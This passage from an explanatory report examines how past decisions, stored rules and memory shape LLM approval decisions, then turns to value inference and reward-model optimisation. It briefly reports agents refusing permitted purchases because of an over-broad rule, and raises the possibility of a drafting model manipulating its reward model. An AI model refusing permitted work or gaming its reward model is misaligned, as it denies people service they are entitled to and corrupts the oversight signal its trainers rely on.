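These agreement rates don't test the second reviewers' own judgement. Du and colleagues also explain that these reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had made an extra check, such as consulting a supplier database. If the file omits that check, two appeals can look identical but have opposite decisions. Written reasons may not supply the missing information. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), which discusses storing organisations' decisions for AI systems to use, warns that recorded reasons are often justifications written after the decision.

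### The hot-water refund

A model can reach a high agreement rate either by applying the written policy or by copying the past decisions shown beside it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing the recorded decisions while keeping the facts the same. They worked mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

In one test request, an Airbnb guest who booked an apartment for five nights asks for a refund because the shower goes cold after about ten minutes. The guest reported the problem on the first day, with a video, and stayed. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, paraphrased from Airbnb's, covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences.

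The researchers wrote six precedents, each a near-copy of the request. Three were weak claims, which the rules reject: the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour, or the guests complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. Three were strong claims, which the rules accept: the host cancelled the day before, there was no hot water in winter, or there was no running water. DeepSeek decided the original request six times in each condition.

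| Past cases shown | Recorded decisions | Refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Deny | 0 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Approve | 6 of 6 |
| Three weak claims | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Three strong claims | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

Switching "deny" to "approve" on the same three weak claims changed the request's outcome from certain refusal to certain approval. In one approval, the model explained that hot water was an advertised amenity that did not work, and cited the relevant clause. A supervisor who read only that explanation would think the policy had determined the decision.

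### Flipping the recorded decisions

The full experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, including those of eBay, Best Buy and Southwest Airlines, and the IRS's rules on waiving penalties. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates. It approved 51.5% of the time when shown no past cases.

| Recorded decisions | Beside strong claims | Beside weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
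| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Yao and colleagues define the *label effect* as the rise in approvals when the same cases carry "approve" instead of "deny". Averaged over the two kinds of claim, it is

((40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)) ÷ 2 = 39.1 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of 28.7 to 49.0. The effect was positive under all nine policies.

Telling the model to discount past decisions reduced the label effect but did not remove it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without any warning. It fell to 21.8 points when the instructions added that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide the outcome, and to 29.1 points when they said not to rely on recorded decisions at all. The difference between the two instructions may be due to chance. In a test with invented organisations, letting DeepSeek reason in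 writing before it answered also reduced the effect, from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

The researchers chose these requests from 310 candidates they wrote with an AI assistant, keeping the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts. They wanted close calls because a precedent can affect those decisions most. The requests are therefore not a sample of what a refund desk receives, and the effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

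Four attempts don't reliably identify requests on which the model's answers are closely divided, though. A request that the model approves 90% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of a split result (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 0.34). In 34 further attempts per request, only 24 of the 65 requests had approval rates between 25% and 75%. The label effect was 35.1 points for those 24 and 41.5 for the other 41, so the labels also affected decisions on requests for which DeepSeek usually gave the same answer.

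Uncertain cases are also the most affected by a weaker influence, the model's own earlier verdicts in the same conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers about other items. The earlier answers moved later ones by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model had been uncertain. About 7% of the replies were unreadable, and the average effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

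### The facts push the other way

Past cases can influence a model even when the recorded decisions are hidden. In that condition, DeepSeek's approval rate was about 24 points lower when the past cases were strong claims than when they were weak ones. Yao and colleagues call this difference the *facts contrast*. In the Airbnb example, a rental with ten minutes of hot water looks tolerable next to one with no running water, and DeepSeek's response described the problem as a minor inconvenience.

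They offer two explanations. The model may compare the request with the strong claims and detect what the request lacks, even if the rules don't make that difference decisive. Or the strong claims may raise the standard for approval. The contrast was about 25 points both for requests that human annotators would approve and for those they would deny, which doesn't favour either explanation.

The effects of the past claims' labels and facts nearly cancel when the labels are correct. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests shown beside strong claims correctly marked "approve" and 32.1% of those shown beside weak claims correctly marked "deny", a gap of about 8 points. When every label was wrong, the gap was 70 points, because label and facts pushed in the same direction. A weak claim that someone wrongly approved makes the new request look good by comparison and also sets an example of approval.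 A desk that tested its system only with accurate precedents could therefore conclude that precedents hardly matter and miss how much a wrong one could change a decision.

### Smaller and larger models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on small, middle and large models from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families, listed in that order below. Some of the original near-copies depended on a different rule from the request, as the cancelled booking does. They also added a second set of same-rule copies, which changed only the facts relevant to the clause that made the request a close call. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

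| Model | Label effect, original copies | Label effect, same-rule copies | Facts contrast, original copies | Facts contrast, same-rule copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
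| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The labels' average effects on Opus and Terra were too small to distinguish from zero. On the same-rule copies, Sol moved slightly but detectably away from the labels. An average near zero can also result from opposite shifts that cancel out. "Approve" labels on the same-rule copies raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

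The facts contrast was statistically significant in all six Claude and GPT models, and on the same-rule copies it was largest in Opus and Sol. A model that is resistant to wrong labels can therefore still be influenced by the cases it is shown.

The comparison between models is limited because the requests were close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the others, and because models within a family differ in more than size. General ability may also be a poor guide to this weakness. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller showing that models can drop an instruction after repeated examples that contradict it, and that standard capability tests are poor predictors of which models will do this.

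Following labels can be helpful. Three annotators decided 40 of the requests from the policy alone and agreed on an answer for each, with 39 clear approvals or denials. Compared with its decisions without precedents, DeepSeek agreed with the annotators 20.5 percentage points more often when the labels matched their answer and 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted it. The gain is consistent with Chen and Zhang's evidence that a community's precedents can guide decisions better than its general rules. But the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so for those the annotators' answers are considered opinions on close calls.

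### Cases fetched from a store

Because a real desk would not choose precedents by hand, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to find the three closest matches under the same policy. For 61 of the 65 requests, the search returned three near-copies of that request.

| | All labels "approve" instead of "deny" | Every correct label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full store | 71.0 points | 24.9 points |
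| DeepSeek, without the request's own near-copies | 25.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, full store | 11.3 points (not significant) | 1.5 points (not significant) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, full store | −1.5 points (not significant) | −1.5 points (not significant) |

The last column shows how far decisions moved towards the wrong labels. The shift is smaller for DeepSeek partly because the three cases could have mixed labels. Flipping two approvals and a denial gives one approval and two denials, a much milder change than going from three denials to three approvals.

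The labels on precedents had much less effect on DeepSeek when the precedents were written for a different, randomly chosen request under the same policy. The effect fell from 39.6 to 6.3 points, and the remaining 6.3 points could be due to chance. A search that finds closer matches may therefore give a wrong label more influence.

Opus and Sol resisted the flipped labels, but even when every label was correct, the retrieved cases lowered their agreement with the human annotators by 19.7 and 15.4 points, respectively, compared with no cases. A desk using one of these models might do better to leave the cases out, although the comparison is based on 39 close calls. It is also unknown how the results would carry over to a real file, where cases are messier and perhaps only a few labels are wrong.

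### When the policy changes

A correct label can become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose a company lets staff accept invoices that differ from the order by up to €250, then lowers the limit to €100. Every past approval of a €180 discrepancy was correct at the time but is now a precedent for breaking the rule. *Agentic Context Management* treats knowing when a past decision has been superseded as a separate problem.

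In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned, and When Should They Be Reasoned?*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured a related weakness of training on past decisions, using a Korean language model for business with 27 billion parameters. The model reads a policy and a customer's message, then chooses among seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, looking something up, passing the case to a person or refusing.

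On 2,800 cases under the kinds of policy it was trained for, the model chose correctly 94.14% of the time when it had to answer immediately with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces. When it first reasoned at length and then wrote its choice in a structured format, it scored 93.46%. The quick answer took about a tenth of a second instead of nine seconds. After a restart, the model changed 0.29% of its quick answers and 3.00% of its reasoned ones.

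The researchers then wrote 300 cases under policies the model had not seen. A program, rather than a person or model, labeled each case with the right action by applying a hidden set of rules.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| Both cases correct, in pairs that differ in one condition | 36.7% | 80.0% |

Reasoning added 17.3 points (95% interval 12.3 to 23.0). The model gave its final choice as one token in both columns, so the answer format can't explain the gain. The model's confidence was not a reliable sign of when it needed to reason, because without reasoning it was often confident and wrong. When only its less confident answers were sent for reasoning, the model reasoned about half the cases and reached 85.7%.

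The model had apparently learned the familiar policies well enough to decide without working through them, which failed when the policy was new. A firm that tested it only on held-back cases from the old policy would have seen no reason to use the slower version. Han and colleagues did not test small amendments to a familiar policy. These might be easier than a new policy because most of the rules stay the same, or harder because the learned answer would conflict with the new text.

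Retraining is a partial remedy. The researchers added training examples that contrasted particular actions, and compared the result with adding the same amount of ordinary business data. Accuracy improved by 17.5 points on choosing between answering and looking something up, and by 20.0 points on choosing between acting and asking for confirmation first. The new examples did not cover the choice between refusing and passing a case to a person, and accuracy there improved by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. After a policy change, a firm can't assume that training a model on one new distinction will teach it the others. These results all come from one model and constructed policies.

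### Giving agents the organisation's rules

Another approach is to store the rules themselves in a form that models can use. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at the software company SAP Signavio for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks such as placing orders. The prototype splits company documents into single rules and stores each one with its source, when it applies, what it requires and why. A person reviews every proposed change. If an invoice limit falls from €250 to €100, staff change one entry and every agent gets the new figure.

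The test used 10 purchase requests at an invented company whose documents contained 11 purchasing rules. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent did what the rules required.

| What the agent could consult | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Passages from a document search | 70% | 80% |
| Stored single rules | 88% | 95% |

Document search missed rules that apply to every request. For example, an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, although a finance policy required one for every purchase. The search looked for passages resembling the request and did not find that policy, so the agent placed the order. The agents with stored rules erred mainly by refusing permitted purchases, because the software had made one rule too broad when extracting it.

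With only ten requests, each one changes the result by ten percentage points, so the exact figures mean little. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the agent all nine documents because, they argued, large firms have too many. They didn't compare stored rules with past cases either. Past practice can still shape the rules in their design, since repeated corrections by staff can become a proposed rule. A reviewer then has to decide whether the habit was right, which nobody did at St George's.

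### Decisions that return to the file

If a refund desk stores its model's decisions as new precedents, the model can repeat its errors in later cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to repeat the output of a stored case when the new task closely resembles it. On questions about medical records, an agent with a fixed store of 100 cases was right 16.9% of the time. Storing every new answer reduced this to 13.0%, while storing only the answers that matched the known solution raised it to 38.9%. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, and a refund desk rarely has a known solution to check against.

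Deleting the original error may not be enough, because some agents also store general lessons drawn from their past work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty lesson can shape new cases, from which the agent draws the same faulty lesson again. They propose keeping only the records of what happened, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried, this did better than storing lessons, although the records can still contain actions taken on bad guidance.

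Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that even a correct earlier exception can make models more likely to break a rule on a similar item.

### An audit for operators

Yao and colleagues designed their experiment so that an organisation can repeat it with its own model, policy and files:

1. Run a range of requests several times with the policy alone, and keep those the model approves between 25% and 75% of the time.
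2. For each one, write three near-copies that the rules clearly approve and three that they clearly deny.
3. Show the model each group of three with "approve" labels, with "deny" labels and with none, and calculate the label effect and the facts contrast.
4. Let the desk's own search choose the cases, then flip the stored labels and count how many decisions change.

Each decision needs a new conversation, because Temkit's results show that earlier verdicts can affect later ones. The comparison of Claude and GPT models took 2,730 short decisions per model, which most organisations could afford.

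If the label effect is large, the operator should check the stored decisions, because a warning in the instructions is unlikely to remove the effect. If the facts contrast is large, deleting the decisions but keeping the cases won't solve the problem. The operator should also look at requests one by one, because opposite shifts can cancel in the average, as they did for Opus.

Neither number measures whether the precedents improve the decisions. To find out, staff have to decide the same requests from the policy, without seeing the past cases or the model's answers. Where the policy is vague and the record is sound, the desk may want a large label effect. It should repeat the audit whenever it changes models. Moving from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would lower the label effect by about 34 points and triple the facts contrast on the same-rule copies.

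## Inferring values from behaviour that contains mistakes

The refund desks, like most of the systems described so far, used past decisions as answers to reproduce or follow. Another proposal is to treat those decisions as evidence of what the staff were trying to achieve. The system would infer their goal and pursue it without repeating their mistakes, but it would need information beyond the decisions themselves to tell which ones were mistakes.

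### From behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does the reverse. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their view that a reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what to do in each situation. A goal may also apply to new situations. For example, an official who wants to prevent floods can judge a type of building that the permit office has never seen, where copying past decisions may give no guidance.

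Inferring values from behaviour is difficult because many goals fit the same behaviour. If every action has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. Adding 5 points whenever an official sends a file for inspection and subtracting 5 when it comes back does not change it either, provided every file comes back. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on behaviour can separate goals that differ only by bonuses of this kind.

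Researchers therefore add further conditions. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that are non-zero in only a few situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a newer condition. If researchers already know one way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation, they can identify the reward exactly. These methods can work well when people make good decisions.

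### Repeated mistakes look like preferences

The most common allowance for mistakes is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

probability of an action ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When *β* is zero, people choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best action.

For the grants office, with *β* set to 1, the formula gives the value of approving an applicant rather than refusing them as the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to refusals. This value is 2.2 for a qualified applicant from district A, 0.4 for a qualified applicant from district B, and −2.2 for an unqualified one. The inferred values include the clerks' bias, because approving a qualified applicant seems to matter over five times as much in district A as in district B.

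A system that pursued this goal without error would make the same decisions as the system that imitated the clerks. It would still give every grant to district A if there was money for only 300. For single decisions like these, inferring a goal with this error model amounts to imitation with the random errors averaged out.

### One permit desk, three explanations

Suppose a permit desk receives applications from two districts, Westside and Eastside, and every application meets the written rules. The officials approve all the Westside applications and refuse all the Eastside ones. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

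| What the officials value | How they choose | What a system would do if it pursued that goal without error |
|---|---|---|
| Approving everyone who meets the rules | They do what seems best, but wrongly believe that Eastside applications break the rules | Approve both districts |
| Keeping Eastside out | They do what is best for that goal | Approve Westside, refuse Eastside |
| Admitting only Eastside | They do what is worst for that goal | Refuse Westside, approve Eastside |

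The third explanation fits the desk's decisions as well as the other two do. Most people would dismiss it immediately, but only because of what they already know about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a goal *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. A pair fits the behaviour *π* if

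*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any goal. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that goal, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever goal it is given.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, however a system acts, its loss under some goal is at least half the largest possible loss. At the permit desk, suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Approving an Eastside application loses 2 points if the officials value exclusion, and refusing it loses 2 if they value fairness. Tossing a coin reduces the system's worst expected loss to 1, which is the lowest it can achieve.

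Collecting more decisions wouldn't help. The theorem already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. They show that three useless explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be:

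- The officials have no goal and act from fixed habit.
- Their goal in each case is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- Their goal in each case is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always fail.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the desk's decisions has 10,000 characters. For any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the goal must produce those decisions. If that step takes 20 characters, the explanation needs at least 9,980. A useless explanation is the 10,000-character program with a few characters added, so it is close to the minimum. A realistic explanation would also have to specify when the officials misjudge an application and by how much, so it would probably be longer.

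That last step is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are qualitative. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any account includes judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine.

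Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the goal in any explanation, and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, gives the same behaviour with a program of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what people value from its exact opposite, and confusing the two is the most harmful mistake a system could make here.

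The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the true explanation first. The theorem also covers only outward behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is true, provided they interpreted her reasoning correctly.

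People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a system given a few of these assumptions could learn the rest from data.

### Modelling the mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considers finding any reasonable account of what that person wants a wide open problem. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only allows a system to mimic the person. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair" because it determines which behaviour to discard.

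Ordinary training can't find that model, because it selects for accurate predictions. At the permit desk, a model that treats the Eastside refusals as mistakes predicts them no better than one that treats them as deliberate. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

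The bail study is a partial exception to his point about mimicry. The model of the New York judges did better than the judges, but it implicitly treated any random variation in their decisions as a mistake. It kept the errors that the judges shared and couldn't separate them from omitted goals, such as keeping a parent with their children.

Some errors are linked to circumstances that an organisation could record. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Yet developers who train systems on radiologists' readings typically don't collect data on hours worked. If they did, they could train a system to predict what a radiologist would say when fresh. This relies on the sensible but normative assumption that the fresh reading is closer to the radiologist's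 real judgement.

Recent work models other specific errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that people share one goal across decisions but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. It cites experiments in which models with limited planning explained people's choices better than models with full planning. Under such a model, an official who refuses a permit and then has to handle a costly appeal might have failed to foresee the appeal rather than been indifferent to its cost.

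*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still learning what works. If a person's average loss per decision eventually shrinks to zero, an observer can do well by assuming that the latest action is the best one. But the observer can't be sure of learning how much better it is, or how the other actions compare. To learn those things, the observer needs a stronger assumption, for example that the person is noisily rational and that their own estimates converge on the truth. Neither assumption is safe at the permit desk, because officials who refuse every Eastside application never see how those projects would have turned out.

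Some biases never fade. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses between options and may misperceive the results:

perceived success rate = *u* × true success rate + *v* × (1 − true success rate),

where *u* is the chance of seeing a success as a success and *v* the chance of seeing a failure as one. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 60% of the time, and the person notices only half of the successes. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40% and 30% of the time. In simulations with up to 800 choices, every method of telling the two apart from their choices alone was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the true results could tell them apart, so an organisation that records outcomes has an advantage.

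Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which people discount failures of an option they already believe in. An observer can test for this by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to tell the two apart about 95% of the time. The test can miss the simpler bias in the previous example. Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures would be too disruptive for real users, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

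All these methods assume that there is a goal to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which goal someone has is different from being unsure whether they have a single goal. It also argues that inverse reinforcement learning turns a description of what people do into a norm for what a system should do. The first objection is particularly strong for an organisation, because its record may mix decisions by officials who disagreed about the purpose of the rules.

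### Treating a stated goal as evidence

An organisation that can't infer its goal from behaviour could try to write it down, but written goals are also imperfect. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a stated goal as an observation about the true one, made by someone who had particular situations in mind. They assume that a designer is likely to state a goal to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in those situations:

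P(stated goal | true goal, known setting) ∝ exp(*β* × average true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in that setting).

In their experiments, a goal is a list of weights, one for each feature of the behaviour, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let *s* be the stated weights, *w* the true weights and *M* the known setting, and let *f* be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it pursues *s* in *M*. The formula becomes

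P(*s* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* *w* · *f*),

where *w* · *f* means multiplying each feature by its true weight and adding up the results. Here *β* is how good the designer is at stating goals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal:

P(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* *w* · *f*) ÷ *Z*(*w*) × P(*w*).

P(*w*) is the probability of the goal before anyone states one, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the goals the designer could have stated.

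Suppose a designer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, having only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava. No route in the known setting crossed lava, so the lava feature was always zero and its weight never affected a route's score. The stated goal therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. A robot that took the goal literally would assume that lava carries no penalty and could cross it.

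Because uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had it consider a sample of possible true goals and give each step of a route its lowest score under any of them. They tested this in simulation, with a training map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava. The literal robot drove through lava when that was shorter, while the cautious one went around it.

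In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. The method still worked well when the designer's goal used the readings directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The cautious robot then had to infer the goal from routes planned on the sorted map, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about. The literal robot was more likely to cross lava, because the classifier could misclassify a lava square as the target. An organisation could hide unfamiliar cases from its system in the same way if it first forces every case into an existing category.

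The robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good as well as those that are bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their error model is also simple, and they leave systematic bias in the designer to future work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the method takes as known both the goals that the designer could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each. If the permit desk's managers wrote a rule to exclude Eastside, the method would treat it as a sincere attempt to state a good goal.

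### Policies, appeals and second thoughts

An organisation can usually learn from more than its past decisions, such as a written policy, successful appeals, and officials' reconsidered judgments. But these are also things people did or said, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when they are added to the record. The permit officials could have written fair rules to conceal their real aim. The extra evidence helps only when combined with an assumption about when people are likely to express what they value. The organisation can at least state that assumption and let others challenge it.

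A written policy is most informative about the kinds of case its authors had in mind. The caregiver assessment in the first section included a question about foot problems, but its authors presumably weren't thinking of people who had lost a foot. A system using inverse reward design could treat such a case as unfamiliar and refer it to a person. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) shows how to cover more situations by having designers state a separate goal for each of several settings. The system then combines these goals as separate observations of one true goal. Similarly, the permit desk could write separate guidance for houses, shops and market stalls instead of one rule for all three.

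Asking officials what they believe can help separate prejudice from factual error. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, found that fewer than 7% of the economics papers on discrimination they reviewed took mistaken beliefs into account. Suppose an official grants a permit if

believed chance that the applicant will comply − dislike of the applicant's district ≥ 70%.

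An Eastside applicant's true chance of complying is 80%. An official who knows this but subtracts 15 points for dislike arrives at 65% and refuses. An official with no dislike who wrongly believes the chance is 65% also refuses, as does one who believes it is 72% and subtracts 7 points. Bohren and colleagues call a set of such combinations of belief and dislike an isodiscrimination curve. Data on Eastside permit holders would show that 80% comply, so an official who refuses can't have both correct beliefs and no dislike. The data wouldn't show which of the three combinations led to the refusal.

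One proposal is to ask decision-makers for their beliefs, vary how much information they see, or give them the correct figures. If an official says 65% and starts approving after seeing the true figure of 80%, the refusals came from a mistake. If the official already believed 80%, the refusals came from dislike. This is more useful than a general theory of human error because it tests two specific explanations, but it depends on honest answers, and an official who knows that prejudice is forbidden has a reason to report a low estimate.

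Appeals identify particular decisions as mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study a system that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the system surprises the person by choosing badly, the person demonstrates what they wanted, and the system tries to keep these surprises few. A real appeals process can miss mistakes. Suppose 100 people are refused, 10 appeal and 8 win. Even if the reviewers are always right, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 8 to 98. Appeals also miss permits that were wrongly granted, because the people who received them have no reason to appeal. A reversal may also reflect new information, as it often did on the e-commerce platform, so the file should record whether the reviewer saw the same facts as the first official.

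Officials can also decide old cases again, with more time and with the district hidden. An official might then approve an application they refused when the district was visible. One of those decisions must be wrong if the district is irrelevant, but the desk has to decide whether it is. Reconsidered decisions can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and a study in which the order of questions affected the values people reported. An organisation that uses reconsidered decisions as its standard therefore has to choose the procedure in advance, including what officials see and whose arguments they hear. Otherwise, whoever arranges the review can influence which values the system infers.

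## Optimising a learned stand-in for human judgement

An organisation that asks its officials what they value, or infers it from their choices, gets a formula for scoring possible decisions. The formula will be wrong in places, and the damage depends partly on how hard another system searches for a high score. Developers of language models routinely face this problem when they train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a second to produce answers that the first scores highly.

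### From recorded choices to a target

Suppose a council uses a language model to draft replies to complaints. Staff read two drafts for the same complaint and record which is better. A *reward model* learns from these records to give any draft a score. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

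probability that staff prefer draft A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that staff will choose A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the predicted probability of the choices staff made. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

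The council can then use the score as a target in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the drafting model writes *n* drafts and the council sends the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the drafting model writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

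Comparisons held back from training show how well the reward model predicts staff choices between ordinary drafts. They are a less reliable guide to how accurate its scores are after optimisation, because optimisation favours drafts that the original model would rarely have written.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it. Each could happen at the council:

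- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If managers promote the clerk with the fewest overturned decisions last year, they will probably get a good clerk who also had an easy run of cases.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches cases unlike those in the record, where the old relationship no longer holds. Past replies ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones resolved more complaints. A system that learned "longer is better" could send 3,000 words, which few people would read.
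- Causal: someone changes the proxy directly, and the goal doesn't follow. Clerks who wrote detailed notes made fewer mistakes because they were careful people. If managers order everyone to write detailed notes, the notes will get longer but the careless clerks may make as many mistakes as before.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. If the council pays repair firms for each complaint they close, a firm can close complaints before it has repaired anything.

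The policing feedback loop described earlier fits the causal type, since patrols changed the records that directed later patrols.

A reward model can fail in all four ways. Staff choices are noisy, and optimised drafts can be unlike anything staff compared. The model may have learned to score something that accompanies quality, such as length, rather than quality itself. A capable drafting model might also find ways to manipulate the reward model.

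Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, says it seems the easiest type to overcome, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. These views are compatible, because discounting gives a realistic forecast of how good the winner is but doesn't make the winner the best candidate. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this type belongs under Goodhart's law, since the law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong and this may be only the ordinary result of an imperfect correlation.

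### Choosing the best of many drafts

The simplest case shows how large that ordinary cost is. Suppose

proxy score = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances add, so the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since the true value and the error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score. In general,

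expected true value = proxy score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error),

which is half the proxy score here.

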